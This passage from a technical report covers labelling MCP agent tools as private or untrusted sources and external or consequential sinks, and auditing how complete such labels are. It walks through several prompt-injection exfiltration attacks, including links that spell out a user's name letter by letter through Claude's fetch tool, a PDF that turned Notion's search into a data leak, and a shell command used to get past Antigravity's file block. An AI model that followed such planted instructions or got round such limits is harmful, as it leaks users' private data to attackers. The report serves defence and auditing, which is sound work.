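Hungerford and colleagues defend the hints on practical grounds. A company can trust the servers it runs itself and use their annotations to decide which calls need approval. For other servers, a client can combine the hints with other evidence, so an occasional false hint need not decide the outcome. They agree with the critics that an untrusted `readOnlyHint` does not justify skipping a confirmation, and that firm guarantees must come from controls such as network restrictions. They also acknowledge that most clients treat any installed server as trusted, which makes the distinction between trusted and untrusted servers less useful.

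As a compromise, a client could let untrusted hints add restrictions but never remove them. Believing a server operator's claim that a tool is destructive leads to little more than an extra prompt. However, current hints from an untrusted server have almost no security value for a client that strictly applies MCP's defaults, because it should already assume that the tool is destructive and contacts the outside world. A hint that the tool is destructive adds no restriction, and the client must ignore any claim that it is harmless.

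A hint about private data would be different, because clients currently make no assumption about whether a tool returns private data. If a server declared that a tool returned medical records, a client could restrict where the agent sent them, even without trusting the server. A false declaration would cause needless restrictions, and a hostile operator could make many false declarations to wear down the user with prompts. The developer would still have to find undeclared private sources some other way, because a tool without a declaration might still return private data.

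## Which agent tools and resources should count as sensitive?

A tool can be harmless in one agent and dangerous in another. A mail search reveals nothing to outsiders if the agent has no way to send data out, so the developer who assembles the agent has to decide what roles its tools have there. The following procedure breaks that decision into seven steps:

1. State the harms to prevent, and decide who counts as an outsider.
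2. List each operation separately, even if one service offers several.
3. Ask four questions about each operation. Can it return confidential data? Can its output contain an attacker's text? Can it carry data to an outsider? Can it change anything that matters?
4. If an answer depends on the file, recipient or database table, put the label there and not on the whole tool.
5. Add the ways in and out that aren't tool calls.
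6. Choose a default for anything that isn't on the list.
7. Check which roles can come together in one session.

The evidence for these steps comes from research papers, company guides and attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products.

### Stating the harm

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents a system for restricting the code that agents write. The system is meant to prevent leaks of private data and unauthorised actions triggered by untrusted content. A developer also needs to know what an action could damage. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under a policy, lists files, credentials, memory, outside services, the integrity of tool results and audit logs. A tool that can delete audit logs is a consequential sink even if it can't touch the user's documents.

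Changing who counts as an outsider can change the whole catalogue. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* treats even the cloud-hosted model that runs the agent as untrusted. Under that assumption, private data leaks as soon as it enters the model's context, so the system can use a separate local model to process it. A company that has agreed to share its documents with the model's provider can leave the model's context off its list of sinks.

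### Deriving labels from a hazard analysis

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives labels from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers use this method in aviation and other high-risk fields to identify accidents that could arise from interactions between parts, even when no part fails.

Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools: `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, Bob, giving the appointment as the reason.

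The analysis has five steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, here the user and the other attendees.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. For the user, privacy becomes a leak of private information. For the attendees, timely news becomes a late notice.
3. Find the agent behaviour that could cause each loss.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
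5. Turn each requirement into a rule that a program can check.

Doshi and colleagues arrive at two rules. First, an email must not contain anything its recipient is not allowed to know, because the details of an event are private to its attendees. Second, the agent must email each attendee after every update.

Each event that `list_events` returns needs its own label, with the attendees as its permitted readers. A single label for the whole tool could not satisfy both rules, because marking all its output private and blocking all later email would prevent the leak but also stop the notices that the second rule requires.

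Doshi and colleagues propose four ways to enforce such rules: block a flow, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user. They also want MCP servers to supply labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. A label could be "unsure", which would prompt a question to the user.

They tested the idea only in Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed harmless sequences such as rescheduling a meeting. These results support the logic of the rules when the labels are right, but they don't show whether developers would think of the relevant harms.

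Hazard analysis can find losses that a list of sources and sinks would miss, such as an attendee never hearing about a change. But developers must repeat it for each agent. Doshi and colleagues recommend it for agents with a narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to write for a general assistant. The four questions about roles are a more practical starting point for general assistants.

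### One tool with several roles

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to assess each action separately, because searching tickets, changing records and sending data outside carry different risks even within one familiar service. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) applies a similar rule to a list of 15 permissions for office agents, separating reading from writing where the risks differ. Reading mainly creates a risk of leaks, while writing can let an attacker impersonate the user or leave something behind. Each permission must also correspond to a credential that a company can grant, so Noyan rejected broad permissions such as "internal search".

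An operation may still have several roles after this division. A web fetch returns text that an attacker may have written, and the address it requests can carry data out. If an injected instruction causes the agent to open an address with private data added to the end, the attacker can read that data in the web server's log.

Anthropic tried to prevent this in its Claude assistant by restricting which addresses the fetch tool could open. Claude could not compose an address itself, but it could use addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got round the restriction, because Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's site offered a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link after another. A choice among 26 links conveys

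log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits,

so a ten-letter name takes ten fetches. The attack obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. A fetch tool can therefore be an external sink even if the agent can't write addresses, as long as an attacker can offer it a choice of them.

Web search can also be both a source and a sink. In 2025, Abi Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF that got an agent in Notion, a note-taking product, to put client data in a web address and submit it as a search query. Notion's search tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the data reached the attacker's server.

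### Labels on resources and arguments

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives two examples of harm that labels on tools describe poorly. In one, an agent reads passwords from a settings file while fixing a program and later includes them in an email. In the other, an agent writes to a file path that it should only read from. File and email tools have many harmless uses, so blocking them altogether would stop much ordinary work.

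*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* marks whole folders as classified, which covers everything inside them, including files added later. This works only if people file documents correctly, because a payroll spreadsheet saved in an unmarked folder has no protection.

A label must also apply however the agent reaches the resource. Google's coding tool Antigravity by default blocked its file-reading tool from opening files on a project's ignore list, including one that held access keys. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in which the model read that file with a shell command instead.

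A catalogue should also record who controls each destination, and someone should check the entry from time to time. Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent could send web traffic only to a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's own. PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files to Anthropic's servers with an attacker's account key, so the files went to the attacker's account. In another case, Salesforce's software trusted a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers bought the domain and used it to collect customer data.

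The origin of a tool's argument can matter as much as its value. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that lets developers protect certain arguments and accepts those arguments only from approved origins. The user's instruction and selected application fields count as trusted, but free text from tools does not. Under such a rule, a payment tool could take an account number from the company's supplier records but not from an email.

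### Tools that return more than the task needs

Labels may have to go on individual fields, because many tools return a complete record when the user needs only part of it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads the transaction record and sends the card number and security code as well. Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

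D(over-exposed) = (D(sent) \ (D(needed) ∪ D(requested))) ∩ D(retrieved),

where "\" means "without". In the example, the agent retrieved and sent all four fields, but the user requested only the date and amount. The card number and security code remain, and the task doesn't need them.

AgentRaft tests an agent for such leaks by first working out which tools can pass data to each other. It then writes requests that should lead the agent along each path from a source to a sink. Finally, three language models vote on whether the task required each field the agent sent.

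Lin and colleagues surveyed 6,675 tools in an online directory to find the most common uses. They then built four agents with 121 functions in total and labelled 60 sources and 24 sinks by hand. The agents ran on GPT-5.1.

| What they counted | Total | With over-exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Paths from source to sink | 608 | 347 (57%) |
| User requests, about five per path | 3,035 | 1,158 (38%) |
| Data fields sent in the 1,158 affected runs | 2,756 | 1,803 (65%) |

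The 65% figure excludes runs without over-exposure, so the share of all transmitted fields would be lower. On the affected paths, an average of 3.3 out of five requests caused over-exposure, which suggests that the failure is regular. However, Lin and colleagues filled the test files with a mix of personal and business data and asked for only part of it, so the rates may differ for real files.

The results also depend on the catalogue. Lin and colleagues define a sink as a function that sends data to third parties, but 15 of their 24 sinks write notes, files, folders, bookmarks, charts, dashboards or database records. All 132 paths in the data-analysis agent end at one of these 15, including the 52 with over-exposure. Whether any data reached an outsider depends on who could open the result. The catalogue includes fetching a web page only as a source, so the test could not find leaks through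 the addresses of fetched pages.

The problem also occurs in commercial products. When a user of the email application Shortwave asked an agent to share a workspace ID, the agent also sent secret access tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest splitting broad tools into narrower ones and removing unneeded fields before data leaves. A catalogue can help with removing fields by labelling a card-number column separately from a delivery date.

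### Ways in and out that aren't tool calls

An agent's memory can carry data from one session to another. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes an agent that retrieves a private budget for one user and later reveals it to another. The paper recommends keeping marks on data across sessions, because without them the agent would read the budget from memory as an ordinary note.

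Displaying an agent's output can also leak data. When an application shows an image from the web, it requests the image from a server, and the address of the request can contain stolen data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although no outsider received these messages, researchers found that they could contain outside images. When the user opened a message, the image request could send an attacker links for downloading the user's files. An application that displays such images should treat the display as an external sink.

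Agents can also pass data to each other. Cai and colleagues note that agents interact with sub-agents as well as with memory. If one agent reads a confidential contract and asks another to write a press release about it, the request itself is private and needs a label. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists memory, tool authorisation and delegation between agents as design choices that can contain or amplify an attack in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

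Error messages need the same labels as a tool's normal output. A failed database query might repeat a customer's record, and a website's error page might contain instructions from an attacker. Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before it calls the tool, so *Agentao* treats server descriptions and plugin metadata as untrusted.

### Defaults for unlisted tools and data

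AgentCap refuses any capability that isn't in its catalogue. OpenAI similarly advises companies to block new or changed actions until the person responsible has reviewed them, since an update can add write access to a read-only connector.

Blocking an unlisted tool will usually disrupt less work than letting it run with all four roles. If it ran with those roles, its output would count as private and untrusted, and could restrict every later call in the session.

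Noyan's proposal has three defaults, depending on the risk: deny, allow with a justification, and allow. Reading a file the user has uploaded is allowed by default. That is reasonable for confidentiality, because the user chose to share the file, but the Notion attack began with a PDF containing hidden instructions. The default for trust should therefore be separate from the default for access.

Files and records also need a default label, and a company's existing access settings are a natural choice. If only the finance team can open a document, the catalogue can list that team as the document's permitted readers until someone sets a more precise label.

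### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", bases the argument on the inability of language models to reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions in the content they read. If P, U and E stand for the three capabilities, theft is possible when

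P ∧ U ∧ E,

where ∧ means "and".

One server can provide all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can write, open private repositories and publish text in pull requests. More often, users assemble the combination from several servers. The post by Hungerford and colleagues on the Model Context Protocol blog therefore describes risk as a property of the session. Researchers demonstrated an attack that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a separate tool for running code.

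The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to harmful actions. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision by a person or another reliable check. The rule is modelled on a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, programmers following that guideline should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

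Meta applies its rule to an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment with no private data. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* but objected that an agent with A and C could still do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters to the user, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

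Under Ayzenberg's explanation, a catalogue should count a tool that deletes the user's own files as having both B and C, so a single untrusted web page completes the set. On that reading, the rule agrees with Invariant Labs' pattern for a destructive attack.

The order of events matters too. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate when it switches. The reverse order is dangerous because private data would still be in the agent's context when it reads an attacker's page.

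Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent mistakes. The calendar agent revealed the medical appointment using only private data and outgoing email, a combination the rule permits. Preventing such leaks requires checking whether each recipient may see the data, even when nothing untrusted has entered the session.

### Too many labels or too few

For a policy that asks for approval, a developer can weigh the cost of needless prompts against the damage from unseen leaks. Let p be the chance that a call is harmful, h the damage it would do, q the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful call, and c the cost of an interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

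p × q × h > c.

Willison describes a study in which Anthropic measured q for its coding agent. During a session, researchers replaced one permission request shown to each of 1,053 paid testers with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that its automatic mode, which spares users most of these requests, would have blocked 89% of the commands. At a q of 13.6%, asking is justified only if the expected damage p × h is more than seven times the burden of the interruption, compared with about 1.1 times at 89%.

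Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the result may not apply to other kinds of agent. But Yan's participants also approved most of the unrequested actions they saw. Willison attributes such results to fatigue from constant approval requests. If that is right, each needless prompt lowers q for the prompts that matter, so a wrong entry can weaken the protection correct entries provide.

Developers can reduce the conflict by having the application ask for approval only when private or untrusted data could affect a call to a sink. A long list of sinks then causes few interruptions. Developers need to label sources more precisely, because one mislabelled source can affect every later call, while a mislabelled sink affects only calls to that tool.

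Realistic tasks can reveal labels that are too strict. Noyan had a language model write 600 tasks for employees of a fictional company and found 46 cases in which a task needed a permission the employee's department lacked. Revising both the policy and the tasks reduced this to three. Noyan also proposes an observation mode, in which the system records the calls it would have blocked but lets them run. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less supervised tools, so overly strict labels may also lead to some unseen leaks.

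### An office assistant with twelve tools

Suppose a company gives its employees an assistant with the tools below and treats everyone outside the company, except the model's provider, as an outsider. The table lists every role each tool can have, and the third column shows what determines whether the role applies to a particular call. An asterisk marks a disputed case.

| Tool | Possible roles | Deciding resource or argument | Reason |
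|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | private source, untrusted source | mailbox and sender | mail is confidential, and anyone can send it |
| `send_email` | external sink, consequential sink | all recipients, including copies | a message can leave the company and commit the user to something |
| `list_events` | private source, untrusted source | attendees and organiser | appointments can be personal, and outsiders can send invitations |
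| `update_event` | external sink, consequential sink | attendees | a change disrupts plans, and outside guests may see the new details |
| `read_file`* | private source, untrusted source | folder and author | a file may be a contract or a public manual, and an outsider may have written it |
| `write_file`* | external sink, consequential sink | folder and its readers | writing can destroy earlier work, and a shared folder may have outside readers |
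| `query_customers`* | private source, untrusted source | table and column | card numbers are private, and customers write the comments |
| `web_search`* | untrusted source, external sink | query | anyone can publish a page, and the query leaves the company |
| `fetch_page`* | untrusted source, external sink | address and its origin | the page may contain instructions, and the address can carry data |
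| `save_note`* | consequential sink | who can read the memory | a false note can influence later sessions |
| `recall_note` | private source, untrusted source | labels saved with the note | a note keeps the risks of its original source |
| `calculate` | none | none | it uses only the numbers supplied and changes nothing |

The published lists differ most clearly on web tools. Cai and colleagues list web search only as a source, and Lin and colleagues do the same with page fetching. The attacks on Notion and Claude are good reasons to list both tools as external sinks too.

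Saving a note is a source in the list by Cai and colleagues and a sink in the list by Lin and colleagues. Separating `save_note` from `recall_note` resolves most of the disagreement, because text enters memory through the first and comes back through the second. If several users share the memory, saving a note can also reveal data to the wrong person. Writing a file can do the same, depending on who can open the folder.

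How to classify the customer database is disputed because companies often trust their own databases. In the Salesforce attack, an attacker submitted instructions through a web form for potential customers, and the agent later read them from the customer records. A comments column should not be trusted, though a price column that only employees can edit may be.

Counting each tool in every role it can play, the assistant has five private sources, seven untrusted sources and five external sinks. The three roles of the trifecta can be filled in 5 × 7 × 5 = 175 ways, some of which use the same tool twice. Removing all the untrusted sources would leave five tools, including the calculator. Removing either the private sources or the external sinks would leave seven, but the assistant could no longer read mail in the first case or send it in the second.

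Restricting the tools' arguments keeps the assistant more useful. It could email colleagues without asking, write only to internal folders and change only meetings that have no outside guests. It could search the web freely until it opened something private, and would need approval for web requests after that. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict.

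Labels on individual events also help in the case described by Doshi and colleagues. Suppose the user organised the meeting with Bob, so its details are trusted and both of them may read them. If the assistant reads only that event, it can email Bob the new time. If it also reads the medical appointment, which only the user may see, the permitted readers of anything it writes next are

{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}.

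The system would then stop the email, even if it didn't mention the appointment. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which would let the harmless message through.

Adding a shell would undo much of this work, because a shell can read files, contact websites, change data and run programs. It may therefore have all four roles, and it can bypass labels that the application enforces only on other tools. The company could run the shell in an isolated environment with no network access and only the files needed for the task. The shell's catalogue entry would then depend on those files and on where its output goes.

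## How can the coverage of a catalogue be audited?

A company can check a small assistant's twelve tools one by one, but if its agents can call thousands, it has to estimate how many sensitive tools its catalogue misses. An auditor can do this by labelling a random sample of the tools that are not in the catalogue. The auditor can then test the labels by running some of the tools and tracking known flows.

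### Fixing the inventory

To measure recall, the auditor first needs an inventory of every tool the agents can call. A public registry can't supply one. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the official MCP registry in August 2026, and none contained tool definitions because the registry's format doesn't include them. The auditor instead has to connect to each server and request its tools with `tools/list`.

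An auditor who only reads the servers' source code would miss tools that a server creates while it runs. Shi, Fu and colleagues excluded such projects when they chose their 100 servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that a running server can also differ from its published code because the operator uses another version or configuration. The auditor should therefore connect to the running servers with the same accounts and settings as the agents, and compare the resulting inventory with the tool names in the agents' logs. A name that appears only in the logs means the inventory is incomplete.

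An inventory of MCP tools alone leaves out built-in tools, such as those for files, the web or memory. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of an MCP scanner on recorded agent sessions. The scanner could examine 1,907 sessions, but another 2,068, more than half of the total, used built-in tools and had no MCP server to scan.

When a tool's role depends on the resource it accesses, the inventory should list the resources too. If the inventory counts `read_file` as a single item, a catalogue can have perfect recall and still lack a label for a payroll folder that the tool can read.

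### Counting by tool and by use

A count of tools gives a rarely used tool the same weight as one that agents call all day. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools but 90% of server downloads. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone called the tools. A company can count the calls in its own logs and calculate

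recall by use = calls to listed sensitive tools / calls to all sensitive tools.

If a company's agents make 10,000 calls to sensitive tools in a month and 4,000 of them go to tools missing from the catalogue, the catalogue's recall by use is 60%, even if it lists nearly 90% of the sensitive tools.

Recall by use can also fall when agents change which tools they use, even if no new tools appear. Stein found that tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending email, rose from 27% to 65% of use in 16 months. A catalogue that covered mainly tools for reading data would have covered a smaller share of tool use by the end.

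The count by tool still matters because an attacker may steer an agent towards a tool it rarely uses. A sensible compromise is to label all of the most frequently called unlisted tools and a random sample of the rest.

### Sampling the unlisted tools

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and need to know what share of the relevant ones they found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes how to estimate this by sampling the documents that the search returned and, separately, those it did not. For a catalogue, let N₁ be the number of listed tools and N₀ the number of unlisted ones. If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of sensitive tools in the two samples, then

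recall ≈ N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀).

The auditor can carry out the sampling as follows:

1. Draw unlisted tools at random from the whole inventory, and record the random seed so that someone else can repeat the draw.
2. Mix them with some listed tools, shuffle the order and remove the catalogue's labels.
3. Have two people label every tool separately, using written definitions of the four roles and the tool's code or specification where available.
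4. Calculate how often they agree before they discuss their answers.
5. Have a third person settle the disagreements, and record the cases that remain unclear.

The second step hides from labellers whether a tool is in the catalogue, because they may assume that someone has already judged a missing tool harmless. The calculation should cover sources and sinks separately, since gaps in the two lists multiply.

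An audit should sample individual tools rather than servers. Afsar found that half of the servers in a random sample offered eight tools or fewer, while one offered 300. Tools on the same server are often similar, so 200 tools from five servers give less information about the inventory than 200 tools drawn individually.

### A worked example

Suppose the inventory contains 2,000 tools and the catalogue lists 300 of them as sensitive. The auditor checks all 300 and finds that 240 (80%) belong on the list. Two people then label 200 of the 1,700 unlisted tools and find four sensitive ones, or 2%. If the sample is typical, the catalogue misses

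1,700 × 4/200 = 34 tools,

and its recall is 240 / (240 + 34), or about 88%.

The estimate depends on only four tools, and another sample might easily have contained two or seven. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of sensitive tools runs from about 0.55% to 5%. Intervals computed this way contain the true share in at least 95% of repeated samples.

| Share of unlisted tools that are sensitive | Missed tools | Recall |
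|---|---|---|
| 0.55% | 9 | 96% |
| 2% | 34 | 88% |
| 5% | 85 | 74% |

The audit therefore can't distinguish a catalogue that misses one sensitive tool in 25 from one that misses one in four. The Wilson formula, an approximation that Kraishan uses, gives nearly the same range, from 74% to 95%. Labelling 800 unlisted tools and finding 16 sensitive ones would narrow the range to roughly 81% to 92%.

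Disputed labels can affect the estimate as much as chance. If the two people disagree about three more tools in the sample of 200 and all three turn out to be sensitive, the estimate of missed tools rises from 34 to about 60, and recall falls to 80%. Mistakes in the other direction are just as serious because sensitive tools are rare in this sample. Wrongly labelling two harmless tools as sensitive would add 17 tools to the estimate.

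Once the company adds the four tools, its catalogue has 244 correct entries, but about 30 sensitive tools are probably still missing. Testing the corrected catalogue on the same 200 tools would give a perfect score, so the next audit needs a new sample.

An auditor can often get a better estimate from the same amount of labelling by dividing the unlisted tools into groups. Suppose 300 of the 1,700 come from servers that have changed without notice. If 10 of 100 sampled tools in this group are sensitive, and 1 of 200 in the other group of 1,400, the estimate is

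300 × 10/100 + 1,400 × 1/200 = 37 missed tools.

Pooling the samples would give 62, because the riskier group makes up a third of the sample but less than a fifth of the unlisted tools.

Kraishan offers some support for using past changes to form the groups. Servers that had changed their description, package or address while keeping the same name had about three times the odds of a serious finding from a scanner. A server's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings, so an auditor shouldn't leave popular tools out of the sample.

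### A low miss rate can still mean low recall

Kraishan did a similar audit, but of a vulnerability scanner rather than a catalogue. The scanner searched 248,817 files from MCP servers for eight types of weakness and produced 4,719 findings. Kraishan labelled 294 of the findings and judged 56% to be real. Kraishan also checked for misses by reading 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real weakness.

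If the 120 files are typical, the scanner would have found only around 40% of the weaknesses. A miss rate of 1.7% would mean that about 4,100 of the roughly 244,000 unflagged files contain a weakness, while at 56% precision only about 2,600 of the scanner's findings are real. Kraishan reports a higher recall, 94% to 100% for each type of weakness, but within a labelled sample that overrepresents flagged items, as the test of DCIChecker did.

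This figure is rough, because a file can have several findings and the miss rate is based on two files. Kraishan's interval for the miss rate, 0.5% to 5.9%, corresponds to a recall of about 15% to 70%. Kraishan also labelled everything alone, so no second person could dispute a label. Still, the calculation shows why an audit must multiply the miss rate by the number of unlisted items before judging whether the rate is small.

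### When the sample contains no sensitive tools

If the 200 unlisted tools in the worked example had included no sensitive ones, the formula would give a recall of 100%. To find how many tools the catalogue could still be missing, the auditor can calculate the highest share p that leaves a 5% chance of drawing none:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%.

That is about 25 of the 1,700 tools, so recall could be as low as 91%.

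Webber warns that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to take small samples, which are less likely to turn up anything they missed. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents but misses another 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it doesn't return. True recall is 25%, but a sample of 100 unreturned documents would contain no relevant ones about one time in 20, giving an estimate of 100%. If the auditor samples 100 documents from each group, returned and unreturned, the average estimate is 31%, which is still too high.

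*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that two reviewers checked 30 records that the researchers had excluded from a dataset and approved every exclusion. By the same calculation, up to 9.5% of the exclusions could still have been wrong. The paper also gives the reviewers' agreement as 96.7%, or 29 of 30, so they may have disagreed about one record at first.

Afsar handled a similar result more carefully. None of the 194 servers with tools had annotations on only some of their tools, but Afsar reported an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of such servers rather than claiming that none exist. An earlier run had found four among 214.

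These limits account for chance but not for a method that can't detect the problem. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, which gives an upper limit of 0.03%. As Kraishan acknowledges, that limit applies only to instructions plain enough to match the scanner's patterns. Human labellers have the same weakness if they see only descriptions.

### Comparing two independently made lists

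An auditor with two catalogues can use capture-recapture to estimate how many entries both miss. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose two teams independently list the sensitive tools in the same inventory. Team A lists 120, team B lists 100, and 80 tools are on both lists. Team A found 80 of team B's 100 tools, which suggests that A's recall is 80%. If A's 120 tools are 80% of the total, the total is

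120 × 100 / 80 = 150.

The two lists together contain 120 + 100 − 80 = 140 different tools, so about ten are on neither list.

The method assumes that team A is as likely to find a tool that team B missed as one that B found. In practice, both teams find the obvious tools and overlook the same obscure ones. Suppose neither team could recognise another 30 sensitive tools because their descriptions omit what they do. The lists and the overlap would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 150, but the true total would be 180 and team A's recall would be 67% instead of 80%.

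If two teams have the same blind spots, the estimate of missed tools will be too low. This overlap is especially likely if both teams use the same language model or read the same descriptions. To reduce it, one team could work from descriptions and the other from code or observed behaviour.

Wrong entries usually cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If 20 of the 40 tools that only team A listed don't belong there, A has 100 correct entries and the estimated total falls from 150 to 100 × 100 / 80, or 125. Someone has to check both lists before comparing them.

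If the estimate suggests many missing tools, the catalogue probably has a serious gap. A low estimate is weaker evidence that coverage is good, so the auditor would still need to sample the unlisted tools.

### How often scanner alerts survive checking

A security scanner could produce the second list with little effort, but the results may be unreliable. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) tested such scanners on 64,611 different MCP servers, and they rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts in a manually checked sample were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

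A list made from such scanner alerts would contain so many wrong entries that even a good catalogue would seem to have low recall. However, the scanners were looking for security weaknesses, so their precision may differ for sources and sinks. A company would need to check a sample of the alerts before using them in an audit.

Precision can also vary widely within one scanner. In Kraishan's sample, 93% of alerts about software dependencies without a fixed version were correct, compared with 17% of alerts about command injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run commands. The scanner can detect a missing version number from one line of a file, but to detect command injection it would have to trace how the program uses a value later. Labelling a private source is probably more like detecting command injection, because a line that reads a file doesn't show what the file contains.

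*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* tested Cisco's MCP scanner, which reads the list of tools a server advertises, on sessions with and without server tampering. The scanner raised alerts for 15.9% of sessions with tampering and 16.3% of those without, so its alerts gave no useful information about whether tampering had occurred. It missed both harmful changes to the servers' code and hidden instructions in unfamiliar wording.

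### Running tools with marked data

Labels based on descriptions can be wrong, because the description and the code often disagree. The auditor can test them by running the tools in isolation:

1. Start the tool on a separate machine, or in a restricted environment, with test accounts and no real data.
2. Put a different invented string in each argument, file and database field that the tool can reach.
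3. Call the tool with ordinary inputs, then with inputs that cause errors.
4. Record the reply, all network traffic, any changes to files or records, and any programs that the tool starts.
5. Compare these effects with the tool's labels in the catalogue.

| What the auditor observes | Label to check |
|---|---|
| A string from a confidential test file appears in the reply | private source |
| Text from an outsider's test account appears in the reply | untrusted source |
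| A string from an argument appears in traffic to an outside address | external sink |
| The tool contacts an undeclared address, but no string appears | possible external sink |
| A file, record or setting changes, or a program starts | consequential sink |

Cai and colleagues similarly use invented strings to follow data through an agent. NeuroTaint can add a unique code to what a source returns and look for that code in later tool calls. It found all 15 flows in agent TaintBench that this check was meant to catch. An exact match is strong evidence of a flow, but the method misses data that a program has compressed, encrypted or rewritten.

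*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a leak that searching for an invented string would also miss. A tool described as writing text to a file secretly sends its own name and the length of the text to an outside service each time it is called. It doesn't send the text itself, so a search of the traffic for the string finds nothing. The auditor would notice the leak only by recording every connection.

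One proposal uses static analysis, rather than running tools with marked data, to list every effect that a tool's code could have, such as writing to the network, and to show which inputs influence each effect. The list could help an auditor because it covers all possible runs of the program. A test shows only what the tool does on particular inputs, so it could miss a tool that uploads data only on certain dates or for certain customers.

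Developers then wrap risky operations in small sandboxes, which check each file path or network address while the tool runs. Adam and colleagues built a prototype for servers written in Rust and tested it on one server in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Static analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one harmless version, an error that adding the sandboxes corrected. The analysis can't cover what happens inside shell commands or remote services, and the prototype doesn't identify which data is private, so its output could supply evidence for a catalogue but not the complete labels.

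Recording effects also captures a lot of harmless activity. In the study of kernel-level evidence, a second security tool monitored programs' requests to the operating system. It raised an alert in every session, harmful or not, because its default rules reacted to the normal behaviour of the Claude command-line program. The auditor should first record what happens when the agent runs without calling the tool being tested, then look for what changes when the agent calls it.

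Many tools won't run without extra work. Of the 400 servers that Afsar tried to launch, 150 failed to complete the opening exchange of messages and another 53 needed credentials. The auditor should count a tool that doesn't start as untested, not as harmless. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) reports that checking tools by running them took more manual effort per tool than analysing their capabilities, because earlier stages had removed the simpler tools and the researchers had to inspect inputs and results for the rest. An auditor with limited time could run the sampled unlisted tools and the most frequently used listed ones.

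Remote servers are harder to test because the auditor sees only the request and the reply. The auditor can plant a web address in the test data and record visits to it. A visit may show that someone has read the data, but a lack of visits is only weak evidence that no one has.

### Adding and removing entries

The tests so far check whether the right tools are on the list. The auditor also needs to know how much the remaining gaps affect flow detection. Luo and colleagues measured this for Android TaintBench by changing only the list.

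A company could run its own test:

1. Collect flows that it knows about from past incidents, planted test data or a review of the logs.
2. Save the complete logs of those runs, because an agent may choose different tools if it repeats the task.
3. Run the tracker on the logs with the current catalogue.
4. Add every source and sink involved in the known flows, then run the tracker again.
5. Return to the current catalogue, remove one entry at a time and count the flows that disappear.

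NeuroTaint would suit this test because it works on saved logs and developers can edit its policy file.

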